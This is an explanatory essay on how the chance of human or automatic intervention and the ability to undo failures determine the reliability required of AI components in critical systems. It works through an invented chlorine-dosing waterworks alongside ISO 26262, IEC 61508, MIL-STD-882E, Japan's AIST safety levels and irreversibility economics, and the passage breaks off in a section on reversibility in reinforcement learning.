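# Controllability and Reversibility as Grounds for the Reliability Required of AI in Critical Systems

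## What do control, reversal and reliability mean for an AI component in a critical system?

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or cut off a service they cannot do without. Examples include power grids, aircraft, hospitals and chemical plants. Some of these systems now include an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer wrote. It works alongside sensors, valves, alarms, ordinary software and people. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), uses separate terms for the learned component and the whole system, because quality in use comes from all the parts together.

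How reliable the component must be depends largely on what happens after it goes wrong. If somebody can catch a wrong output in time or correct its effects afterwards, the component may err more often than if its errors directly affect a patient or passenger. A dangerous failure is a wrong or missing output that leads to harm unless something intervenes. Controllability is the probability that a person or device stops such a failure before it does harm. Reversibility is how fully people can undo an action's effects, how quickly and at what cost. The required reliability follows from both. It is the highest rate of dangerous failures the component may have while the whole system stays within its tolerable risk, which is the level of risk that those responsible for the system have agreed to accept.

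### One failure at an invented waterworks

In a hypothetical waterworks, an AI sets the chlorine dose every 15 minutes, or 35,040 times a year. An operator can override it. The treated water then stays in a tank for some hours, during which staff can drain a bad batch. Once the water has reached people's homes, nobody can recall it. Too little chlorine can leave bacteria alive, and far too much can make people ill.

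Suppose heavy rain washes soil and bacteria into the river that feeds the works. The AI was trained mostly on data from calm weather, so it leaves the dose unchanged, which is the wrong output. The tank now holds water with live bacteria in it. This is a hazard, or potential source of harm, but harm begins only when the water leaves the tank and people drink it.

No part of the waterworks has broken in this example. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues describe a similar chain of events on the road in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). An automated car has a limited view of what the truck in front is carrying, and it fails to increase its distance when there are sheets of ice on the truck. The short distance is a hazard that results from an omission, and Putze and colleagues stress that omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. This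 case falls under ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for risks that come from the specification or the limits of a function. The older ISO 26262 covers risks from malfunction. A learned component can produce either kind of risk, but failing to adjust the dose in a storm is of the first kind, like the car's failure to increase its distance.

The chain can be broken in two places. The first is control, where the operator sees that the river is muddy and the dose unchanged and raises the dose, or a device blocks the dose automatically. The second is reversal, where the staff drain the tank and lose a batch of water. Draining is slightly hard to classify because it undoes the dose and also stops the harm, since nobody has drunk the water yet. It can count as either control or reversal, but only once in any calculation.

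The same difficulty arises outside waterworks. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for what people and devices do before or during operation, and count most later remedies as oversight. In their example of a factory line with a quality inspector at its end, the inspector's rejections are control if the line and inspector are treated as one system, but a remedy for something that has already gone wrong if they are treated as two. The label depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, so a claim that a failure is "controllable" means little until that boundary is written down.

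### Severity, exposure, safe states and time

Severity is an estimate of how bad the harm would be, and ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the automotive standard, counts only harm to people's bodies and health. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for writing safety standards, also covers damage to property. Critical systems need a broader definition of harm than the automotive one, because a town that loses its water supply is harmed even if nobody drinks contaminated water.

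Exposure is how often conditions would allow a failure to do harm. If the river is very clean, a dose that is somewhat too low may do no harm. A gross overdose is dangerous on any day, so its exposure is much higher. Exposure and failure can share a cause, so multiplying their chances as if they were independent can misstate the risk. In the storm, the same rain that makes a low dose harmful also makes the AI more likely to set one.

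Car makers decide how much protection a hazard needs by combining its severity, exposure and controllability. The ISO definition of controllability relies on "timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside support. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says this could be a problem for vehicles with no crew, and Putze and colleagues propose counting the automated system itself among the things that can avert the harm. The wider definition makes more sense for a waterworks, because a valve that shuts by itself contributes to controllability just as an alert operator does.

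The operator or the valve is there to bring the system to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent. A stopped train is the standard example. Rausand notes in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides, that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. This qualification comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic and computer systems. An aircraft in flight is an example, because it cannot simply stop. The waterworks falls between the train and the aircraft. Closing the tank's outlet keeps bad water away from homes, but it also cuts off the supply, so the operator cannot leave it closed for long.

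All of this has to happen in the time available, which engineers call the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event that would follow if no safety function acted. The definition that the chip maker Analog Devices quotes from IEC 61508 in *The Importance of Time* ends earlier, when the rescuing action must be complete. The earlier deadline is the useful one. At the waterworks, the time starts with the wrong dose, and somebody has to notice, work out what is wrong, decide what to do, and get a valve closed before the first bad water leaves the tank. Even if the tank holds water for hours, the operator has far less time than that if the first sign of trouble is a laboratory result that arrives late.

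### Failures per demand and failures per hour

*Failure Rate*, an entry in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary, defines the rate as the number of failures divided by either the operating time or the number of demands, which are occasions when the component has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* recommends the average probability of dangerous failure on demand for functions that rarely have to act, and the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or constant use. Civil aviation uses an hourly rate and requires catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once in a billion hours.

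Confusing the probability of failure per demand with the frequency of failure can mislead badly. If a plant needs an emergency valve about once a year and the valve fails on one demand in a thousand, the plant can expect about one missed shutdown in a thousand years. An AI with the same failure probability per demand that makes 35,040 dosing decisions a year would set about 35 dangerous doses every year.

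The dosing AI performs a continuous function. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, an automation equipment maker's page that reproduces text from the standards, describes such a function as one that keeps the equipment within its normal safe state, so its dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. One of its examples is burner control in a furnace, and chlorine dosing works the same way. Because the AI always makes four decisions an hour, multiplying the probability of failure per decision by four gives the failures per hour. For a component that acts at irregular intervals, this conversion would first require knowing how often demands occur.

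The tolerable risk for the invented waterworks is one harmful release in 10,000 years, or a chance of about one in 10,000 in any given year. That equals one release per 350.4 million dosing decisions, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The limit covers only harmful releases, so a wrong dose does not count if the operator corrects it or the dosed water is drained away.

Probability can describe the failures of a fixed program if its inputs arrive at random. Some engineers object that such a program fails in the same way every time it is fed the same input. RVS's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, replies that the process presenting the inputs is often random, so the inputs that cause failure also arrive at random.

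The same chapter warns that in IEC 61508 the probability of failure on demand is formally a measure of unavailability, the share of time in which an item cannot do its job. RVS concludes that software that always answers can have zero unavailability and still sometimes answer wrongly. For an AI component, the probability of a wrong answer is what matters, so "failures per demand" has to mean the chance that the next output is dangerously wrong or missing.

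### Why accuracy on a test set is neither

Developers usually report how well an AI component does as its accuracy, the share of cases in a test set that it gets right. This looks like one minus the failures per demand, and under special conditions it is. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes out the quantity that a safety engineer wants, for a program that gives a fixed response to each input:

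$$\text{PFD} = \sum_x O(x)\,P(x)$$

The probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) is the sum of P(x)O(x) over every demand x that could arise. P(x) is the probability that x is the next demand in real use, and O(x) is 1 if the response to x is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. The probabilities P(x) together form the operational profile. Plain accuracy uses the mix of cases in the test set instead of the operational profile, and it usually counts every error equally, including errors that could not hurt anyone.

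Some invented figures show how much the mixture of conditions matters. Suppose the river is calm for 98% of the AI's decisions and stormy for 2%, and the AI sets a dangerous dose once in 10,000 decisions in calm water and once in 100 in a storm. Real use then brings about ten dangerous doses a year, two thirds of them during storms. A test set from a dry summer would give an estimate of three or four a year. A test set that is half storms, perhaps because an engineer wanted hard cases, would give an estimate of about 177. All three figures describe the same component, and each corresponds to an accuracy of at least 99%.

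In a real example Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed its estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, not measured in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021) makes explicit that accuracy testing assumes the test set is statistically representative of real use. When it isn't, testers can partly correct the estimate using a method described in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). They sort the existing test cases into classes and weight each class's results by how often that class occurs in operation. This requires knowing those frequencies, and weighting cannot account for conditions missing from the test set, such as a particular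 kind of storm.

Even a correct reliability figure doesn't establish how safe a component is. As Zhao points out, frequent harmless errors lower a component's reliability without creating any hazard. A component that fails very rarely can also still be too dangerous if nothing stands between its output and the people it affects. If a component sets ten dangerous doses a year and the tolerable rate is one release in 10,000 years, the people and safeguards between the dose and the tap must stop all but about 1 in 100,000 of those doses.

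### Approval, supervision, and action too fast for either

People can be involved in that gap in two ways, or not at all. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 chapter by Koen Cobbaert on medical devices, classifies these three cases by whether a human can act in time.

Under human approval, the AI's proposal takes effect only after a person accepts it. Under human supervision, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. If the operator is inattentive, approval leaves the old dose running, which is harmless on most days but bad in a storm, while supervision lets every new dose through, right or wrong. The AI in the invented waterworks runs under supervision.

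In the third arrangement, the AI acts and nobody can intervene in time. This can be deliberate, as in Cobbaert's example of a robot for eye surgery, where it may be safer to remove the surgeon from the loop because a person cannot sense the situation well enough or decide fast enough. People then supervise largely by reviewing results afterwards, for single patients or whole groups. This review may improve later operations, but it cannot prevent damage the robot has already done.

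Fuel injector pumps work too fast for human oversight, so engineers set the limits beforehand and have the control system enforce them. Manheim and Homewood think this is enough where the designers can formalise all the relevant situations in advance. They think it fails where the context changes or nothing constrains what the system may do.

One device can combine the arrangements, with approval for some functions and no control over others. An override button does not determine which arrangement a plant has. If the waterworks had no tank, treated water would reach the first homes within minutes, and the plant would drop from supervision to the third arrangement with the same AI, operator and button. AIST's integrity levels, which set how rigorously engineers must build a function, also depend on whether people can intervene. For minor injuries, a learned component needs a lower level if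 human oversight can avert the harm than if nothing can.

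## How does the chance of controlling a failure set the required reliability?

A dangerous failure does harm only if it comes when conditions allow harm and nobody stops it. The rate of harm is therefore a product:

$$H = F \times E \times (1 - C)$$

F is the rate of dangerous failures. E is the exposure, here the share of those failures that come when they could hurt someone. C is the controllability, so 1 − C is the chance that control fails. An engineer who already has a tolerable rate of harm can turn the equation round to get the required reliability:

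$$F_{\max} = \frac{H_{\text{tolerable}}}{E \times (1 - C)}$$

In the invented waterworks, the tolerable rate is one harmful release in 10,000 years. Suppose the exposure is 1, so that every dangerous dose would hurt someone if it reached the taps. If nobody can intervene, the AI may set one dangerous dose in 10,000 years. If an operator catches 90% of dangerous doses, control fails one time in ten, and the AI may set one in 1,000 years, or about one in 35 million decisions. The AI described earlier sets about ten dangerous doses a year, far more than either limit allows. Even with this operator, about one a year would reach the taps.

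The formula depends on the share of bad doses the operator misses, so catching half of them only doubles the failure rate the AI is allowed, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. For the same reason, overestimating his catch rate by nine points does more harm when the assumed rate is high. If the designers assume he catches 99% and he really catches 90%, the town gets ten times the harm they planned for. If they assume 59% and he catches 50%, it gets about a fifth more.

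C must also be the share of failures that the operator stops, which can differ a lot from his average performance over time. Suppose he catches 99% of bad doses in calm weather but only 70% in a storm, when alarms are sounding across the works. Storms take up 2% of the year, so his average over time is above 98%. But this AI makes two thirds of its dangerous errors during storms. Calculating releases separately for calm weather and storms gives about 2.1 a year, thirteen times the figure calculated from his average.

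### Drivers and the ASIL

Safety standards mostly let engineers sort each hazard into classes and look up the result, without requiring a measured value of C. ISO 26262 puts a hazard in class C1 if at least 99% of drivers, or of the other road users involved, could usually avoid the harm. The hazard is in C2 if 90% to 99% could, and in C3 if fewer than 90% could.

Severity runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure runs from E1 to E4, and E4 covers situations that take up more than a tenth of operating time. The three classes together determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

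A lane-keeping function might steer a car towards oncoming traffic on a country road. A head-on crash can kill, so the severity is S3, and people who live in the country drive on such roads often enough for the exposure to be E4. If the wheel jerks so violently that many drivers could not correct it, the controllability class is C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D. If the designers limit the steering force so that more than nine drivers in ten could hold the car, the class becomes C2 and the level falls to ASIL C. If practically everyone could hold it, the class is C1 and the level is ASIL B.

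Adding the class numbers reproduces the standard's table of these results: a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. This works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. One step in controllability changes the share of drivers who fail by a factor of about ten, and one step between the upper exposure classes changes exposure by about the same factor. Adding the steps therefore has the same effect as multiplying E by 1 − C. Severity represents the tolerable rate of harm, since people tolerate fatal crashes at a much lower rate than bruises.

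In the same example, the required level rises when drivers stop paying attention. With hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, nearly all drivers might correct a gentle drift, which makes it C1 and ASIL B. If the manufacturer then tells drivers that they may read a book, far fewer will look up in time, and the same drift becomes C3 and ASIL D. The manufacturer then has to develop the steering software to a standard two levels stricter, even if the software itself is identical.

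The percentages are less certain than they look. In an informative annex, ISO 26262 accepts a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope as suitable evidence for C2, but that result only supports a claim that about 85% of drivers would cope, at 95% confidence. Supporting 90% would require all of 29 drivers to cope, and supporting 99% would require all of 299. The annex says a trial large enough for C1 may not be feasible, so C1 usually rests on expert judgement, even though the formula showed that a wrong guess does the most damage in this class.

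A change in controllability class also doesn't always change the target failure rate. For random hardware faults, such as a chip burning out, ISO 26262's target is below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ at both ASIL C and ASIL B. In the steering example, moving from C3 to C2 therefore relaxes the hardware target tenfold, while moving from C2 to C1 leaves it unchanged and only lightens the development work.

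### Industrial plants and military software

IEC 61508 keeps closer to the numbers. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. The level limits either failures per demand or dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | Failures per demand, for functions that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous functions |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
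| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The hourly column applies to the dosing AI. If nobody can intervene, its limit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous doses per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band. If an operator catches 90% of these doses, the limit rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the required level drops to SIL 2. The level drops to SIL 1 only if the operator and the safety devices together catch 99%.

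Engineers who lack the figures for such a calculation can use a risk graph, a decision tree given as an example in IEC 61508. They choose branches according to how bad the consequence would be, how often people are in the danger zone, and whether those people could avoid the hazard. They then estimate how often the unwanted event would occur without the safety function. For avoidance, there are only two options, "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible". Choosing the first typically lowers the required SIL by one, about as much as a catch rate of 90% does in the formula.

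A branch with two options is crude because it treats an operator who catches 90% of failures the same as one who catches 99.9%. People may also answer "possible" too readily, just because someone is nearby. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, suggests conditions for that answer. An alarm must alert the operator that the protection has failed, and there must be a separate way to shut the process down or let everyone escape. The time between the alarm and the accident must be more than an hour, or definitely long enough to act. The waterworks might meet these conditions if a sensor at the tank's inlet raised the alarm and the outlet valve had its own controls.

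The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sorts software into five control categories according to how much can prevent its output from causing an accident. Category 1 software controls hazardous hardware by itself, and nothing can detect its error and intervene in time. With category 2 software, an independent safeguard has time to act. Category 3 software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or has redundant protections. Category 4 software only supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, and category 5 software has no effect on safety.

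Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index. Software with index 1 requires the most work, including safety analysis of the code itself, while software with index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. For accidents one grade below the worst, moving from category 1 to category 2 improves the index from 1 to 2. For catastrophic accidents, which include any death, both categories get index 1. Having time to intervene therefore doesn't improve the index when someone could die, unless the design also prevents the software from acting alone.

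### AIST's levels for learned components

Unlike these schemes, AIST's was made with machine learning in mind. It appears in the third edition of AIST's guideline, which has no legal force, and grades learned components on seven AI safety levels (AISLs). Levels 1 to 4 correspond roughly to SILs 1 to 4. Below them, AIST splits the range where IEC 61508 sets no SIL into levels 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so that less dangerous components still get some graded requirements. A fourth edition of the guideline came out in Japanese in December 2023.

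Developers find the level by looking up the worst harm they expect and how far people could avert it:

| Worst expected harm | Unavoidable | Avoidable via human oversight | Human check or manual operation always needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several deaths at once | IEC 61508 analysis | IEC 61508 analysis | IEC 61508 analysis |
| Death or injury of one person | IEC 61508 analysis | IEC 61508 analysis | IEC 61508 analysis |
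| Permanent disability | IEC 61508 analysis | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
| Serious injury | IEC 61508 analysis | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that the victim can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| None | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

If an error could permanently disable someone and nobody could prevent it, the developers must carry out a full analysis under IEC 61508 or a similar standard for their field. If human oversight could prevent it, the component needs AISL 2. If the system cannot act without a human check, AISL 1 is enough.

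Where someone could die, all three columns refer to the analysis, in which engineers assign safety functions to the parts of the system. The SIL assigned to the learned component becomes its AISL. The operator's help can still count, but the engineers have to argue for it in the particular system, and they get no fixed reduction in the required level for having a person in the control room. This seems right, since a table that covers every industry can't account for whether the operator has four hours or four seconds to respond.

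AIST does not expect anyone to assign AISL 3 or 4 directly to a learned component. If the analysis leads there, the designers should rearrange the whole system so that less of the risk depends on the component. At the waterworks, where contaminated water can kill, the dosing AI would need SIL 3, and therefore AISL 3, without any control, so the engineers would have to redesign the system. With an operator who actually catches 90% of the bad doses, the AI needs SIL 2 and the design is barely acceptable. The table can therefore rule out a design in which nobody is able to intervene, as well as adjust the amount of work.

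A second table covers economic losses, and in it oversight lowers the required level even for the most severe damage. Damage that threatens a company's survival calls for AISL 4 if nobody can avert it, AISL 3 if human oversight can, and AISL 2 if a human check is always necessary. Since learned components may not be used at levels 3 and 4, an AI whose error could bankrupt its owner would need a person to check its decisions, or some other change to the design.

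### A refinery under Japan's plant-safety guideline

Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes adapted AIST's first edition for refineries and chemical plants and made it stricter. Its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) prohibit giving a learned component any safety function of SIL 2 or higher. Under that rule, an operator at the waterworks who catches 90% of the bad doses would no longer be enough. The plant would have to stop 99% of them or find another way to bring the AI down to SIL 1.

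The table's columns also differ. The first applies when the AI's output directly controls the plant, the second when the AI decides but a person always confirms the decision, and the third when the AI only offers information and a person decides. Human approval belongs in the second column, whereas AIST's wording seems to put it in the third. Human supervision, as at the waterworks, appears to fall in the first column because each dose takes effect before anyone has confirmed it, so having an operator watch would not by itself lower the required reliability.

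If an error could kill or disable someone, or cause at least 100 million yen of direct damage, every column leads to an IEC 61508 analysis. If it could cause lesser injuries that need medical attention, or at least 10 million yen of damage, only the third column avoids the analysis and gives AISL 0.2 instead. For very slight injuries and smaller losses, the second column gives AISL 0.2 and the third gives 0.1. The Council deliberately left out how often the dangerous situation arises and treated it as frequent in every case. This is like setting the exposure to 1 in the formula, which is crude but errs on the safe side.

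One of the guideline's five worked use cases concerns an AI that recommends the best operating settings for a plant. A refinery might use one when it switches from one crude oil to another. The Council says that an experienced operator making this switch adjusts more than ten settings at once for about half a day, and that mistakes can damage equipment. In the use case, the AI calculates the settings from the plant's sensor readings. It belongs in the third column because the operator compares its recommendations with other sensor data and his own experience before deciding what to do.

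Two further layers protect the plant. An external safety mechanism, which is a device or program separate from the AI, monitors the AI's settings and limits them if they become dangerous. Alarms and an emergency shutdown system work independently of both the AI and this mechanism. Because these layers protect the plant even if the AI is wrong, the Liaison Council concludes from its analysis that the AI needs no SIL. The AI's level is then between AISL 0 and 0.2, depending on the remaining harm. If a bad setting could still seriously injure someone, the table gives 0.2. A safety mechanism that runs constantly and is designed under the functional-safety standards can lower this one step to 0.1. If death is possible under the table but the detailed analysis has found no need for a SIL, the analysis takes priority and the AI gets 0.2.

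The Liaison Council warns that other plants may get different results, and the real cases in its *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) show how. Yokogawa Electric and the chemical company JSR have an AI much like the one above, which proposes energy-saving settings for an operator to accept or change. The oil company ENEOS and the AI developer Preferred Networks instead send their AI's settings straight to the plant, though interlocks and safety valves remain in place. By the guideline's definitions, their system belongs in the table's first column. If its errors could seriously injure someone, the table would no longer give a level and the engineers would have to do the analysis. The summary does not include the levels the companies chose.

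ENEOS also required its AI to indicate when the plant has moved outside the conditions the AI was trained on. The developers have to keep down the rate at which it mistakes unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones. The warning gives operators a reason to look more closely when errors are most likely. The same feature could have helped with the dosing AI in the storm. According to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an AI system the two companies developed is now in regular operation on two units at the Kawasaki refinery. One of them, a crude-oil distillation unit, has 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to watch.

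A pipe-inspection AI from Mitsubishi Chemical and the electronics company NEC shows why assigning a whole system to one column can be a problem. The AI grades corrosion in photographs of pipes as A (act now), B (keep watching) or C (no problem), and an engineer checks the photographs graded A or B. The dangerous error is a badly corroded pipe graded C, which an engineer who checks only A and B will never see. The Liaison Council notes that if nobody confirms the C grades, the system falls into both the first and second columns. Staff still patrol the pipes, so they have another chance to spot the corrosion.

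The waterworks could have the same gap. In the storm, the AI's error is failing to change the dose. Even an extremely careful operator who reviews every dose change could miss this error, because there is no change to review. A human check of the AI's alarms or actions does little to catch its failures to raise an alarm or act, so controllability has to be estimated for each kind of error.

The guideline also requires stronger evidence for machines than for people. Engineers may take credit for an independent protective system only if they have confirmed its reliability with the methods of the functional-safety standards, but to take credit for a person they only have to establish that person's role in the decision. The table reduces the requirement by the same amount for an operator who studies each proposal and for one who clicks "accept" from habit, although the second contributes very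 little control. The evidence on human operators confirms that this is a problem.

### What a level requires of a developer

A level comes close to guaranteeing a failure rate for hardware, but it mainly prescribes how carefully people must develop software. The Liaison Council explains that engineers find it difficult to set a failure probability for software, so IEC 61508 instead requires particular development techniques at each SIL. MIL-STD-882E uses its control categories for a similar reason. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data.

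The AISLs follow this approach. The plant guideline sets increasingly demanding requirements at AISL 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for how developers choose their data, train and test the model, and maintain it in use. For example, at AISL 0.1 developers investigate and record the main things that could make the component's quality deteriorate. At AISL 0.2 they must analyse these risks, and their effect on the whole system, with a certain degree of engineering thoroughness. Developers can also satisfy a requirement by explaining why it does not apply.

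These steps are sensible, but a developer could take them all without knowing how often the component fails. The plant's owner and the developer agree on any numerical targets later, based on trial results and the available data. The Council suggests that the SIL 1 band, between one failure in 100 demands and one in ten, can serve as a reference point, and it expects developers to adjust such targets during trials. In the published cases, the requirements are mostly phrases such as keeping errors "within certain limits", and one entry on how early an alarm must sound leaves the number of hours blank.

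The Liaison Council states that a component that satisfies AISL 1 must also conform to IEC 61508 before it qualifies for use at SIL 1. At the waterworks, even if 99% of bad doses are caught, the AI must set no more than one dangerous dose in 100 years. Its developers could meet every requirement of AISL 1 without showing that the AI stays within that limit.

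## Why should a failure that cannot be undone demand higher reliability?

When the operator at the invented waterworks misses a bad dose, the staff can still drain the tank before anyone drinks the water. The AI can therefore be allowed to fail more often than if every bad dose the operator missed went straight to the taps, where nobody could undo the failure. Discovering a fault later also helps less when the failure cannot be undone, because a town can switch off its dosing AI but cannot recall the water people drank last week.

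Reversibility is different from both severity and controllability. A broken arm is worse than slight hearing loss, but the arm usually heals and the hearing may not come back. Draining the tank could count as either control or reversal, and from here on it counts as reversal.

How reversible a failure is depends on how long people take to notice it, how long they take to restore things, what resources that uses and what harm remains afterwards. Suppose water stays in the tank for six hours. If a laboratory result reveals the bad dose after four hours, and the staff need one more hour to close the outlet and open the drain, they finish with an hour to spare. If the result takes six hours, it is too late to drain the tank. Even a successful reversal means losing a tankful of water and some hours of supply, which could be serious during a large fire. If the water has already reached people's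 homes, the staff can flush the pipes and restore a clean supply within days, but some of the people who fell ill may never fully recover.

### Adding reversal to the formula

Let R be the probability that people reverse a dangerous failure in time, given that control has already failed. The rate of lasting harm and the required reliability become:

$$H = F \times E \times (1 - C) \times (1 - R) \qquad F_{\max} = \frac{H_{\text{tolerable}}}{E \times (1 - C) \times (1 - R)}$$

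If the operator catches 90% of dangerous doses, the AI at the waterworks can be allowed to set at most one in 1,000 years. If the staff also drain 90% of the batches he misses, only one dangerous dose in 100 reaches the taps, so the AI can be allowed to set one in 100 years. The limit would be the same if the operator caught 99% and the staff drained none.

R covers only the failures that the operator did not stop, which may be the hardest to reverse. If he missed the bad dose because mud had fouled a sensor, staff who rely on the same sensor won't know to drain the tank. If they drain only half the batches he misses, the limit tightens to one dangerous dose in 500 years.

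The formula also omits the loss from a successful reversal. Let K be the loss when reversal succeeds, including the cost of restoration and any remaining damage, and let L be the loss when it fails. The expected loss per uncontrolled failure is then RK + (1 − R)L. Suppose K is 1% of L. At R = 90%, failed reversals account for most of the expected loss. At R = 99.9%, successful reversals contribute about ten times as much to it as failed ones, so a better drain would hardly help, and the owner would have to make the AI fail less often.

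None of the standards' tables described earlier has a column for reversibility, although some laws and official guidance name it as a criterion. An engineer using the tables can account for it only through severity. In AIST's table, for example, an avoidable permanent disability calls for a higher level than an avoidable serious injury. But severity describes only the worst result. A waterworks with a drain and one without both fall in the row for death, so the engineers can count the drain as a safeguard only by arguing for it in their detailed analysis.

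### The value of being able to change course

Reversibility also matters when an owner decides whether to deploy a system, an argument that comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that people should be more cautious about irreversible development if they expect to learn more about its effects. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using plans for a ring road around Paris that could destroy public forests. A planner who replaces uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

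Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates the argument for a piece of land that a planner can develop now or later. The benefits of development are D₁ in the first period and D₂ in the second. The benefits of preservation are P₁ and P₂, but the planner does not yet know P₂. With probability q it will turn out to be a high value, P₂ʰ, that exceeds D₂. Suppose development looks better on average in the second period. A planner who ignores the chance to learn develops the land whenever D₁ is greater than P₁. A planner who expects to learn P₂ before the second period should develop at once only if:

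$$D_1 - P_1 > \alpha\, q\,(P_2^{h} - D_2)$$

The factor α discounts the second period's benefits to their present value. The right-hand side is the expected loss in the cases where the planner would undo the development if they could.

The same reasoning applies to an invented AI system that earns 10 a year for two years if it is sound and loses 30 a year if it is faulty. The owner can deploy it now or run a one-year trial without deployment, which earns nothing but reveals any fault. If p is the probability that the system is faulty, and if a year of real use would also reveal the fault, the expected gains without discounting are:

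| Choice | Expected gain over two years | Gain if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now and withdraw after a year if faulty | 20 − 50p | 10 |
| Run the trial, then deploy if sound | 10 − 10p | 8 |
| Deploy now with no way to withdraw | 20 − 80p | 4 |

Immediate deployment beats the trial up to a fault probability p of 25% if the owner can withdraw the system after a year, but only up to about 14% if withdrawal is impossible. The expected gain from the first year of use is 10 − 40p, which only has to be above zero if the owner can withdraw the system. Otherwise it must exceed 30p, the expected loss from having to keep a faulty system in the second year.

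Between 14% and 25%, irrevocable deployment still has a positive expected gain, so an owner who asks only whether the system is worth having would deploy it and do worse than with the trial. The gap widens the longer the system stays in use. Over ten years, the limit is still 25% with withdrawal but falls to about 3% without it. A dam controller that the owner can never replace therefore needs much stronger evidence than one the owner can remove next spring.

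Traeger (2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure this advantage. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value of learning if one has preserved the choice. At a fault probability of 20%, waiting a year is worth 8 with the trial's information and 2 without it, so the quasi-option value is 6. The option value used in studies of business investment is the net advantage of waiting over committing now. Committing now is worth 4 here, so the option value is 8 − 4, or 4.

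The case for waiting depends on what the trial can reveal. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. If the trial in the example caught only half of the faults, the limit for irrevocable deployment would rise from 14% to about 18%, and if it caught none, to 25%. The owner would have less reason to wait, even though the system would be no safer. This is a problem for critical systems, because a fault that causes one disaster in 50 years will probably not show up in a one-year trial.

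Some information also comes only from real use. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the argument for caution can disappear if only an irreversible commitment provides the information, with the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. If the dosing AI calculated doses for a year without controlling the valve, its owner would learn a good deal about the doses but less about how attentive the operators will be once the AI is in charge. Deploying the AI with the old dosing method kept ready would reveal both, so the owner has good reason to look for a deployment that can be withdrawn before choosing between an irrevocable one and none.

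Other work supports the basic result, though not in every case. Graham-Tomasi proves that a planner who expects to learn never develops more land at first than one who does not, even when partial development is possible and each additional piece adds less benefit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. The laboratory experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today.

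### Keeping a way back in machine learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, need a definition of reversibility that a computer can use. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as:

$$\varphi_K(s,a) = \sup_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{the agent returns to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps after doing } a\big)$$

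The symbol π stands for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the supremum takes the best policy available. The number is close to R in the waterworks formula, with K as the time limit, but it assumes the best possible rescue, while R depends on the rescue that a tired night shift will actually carry out.

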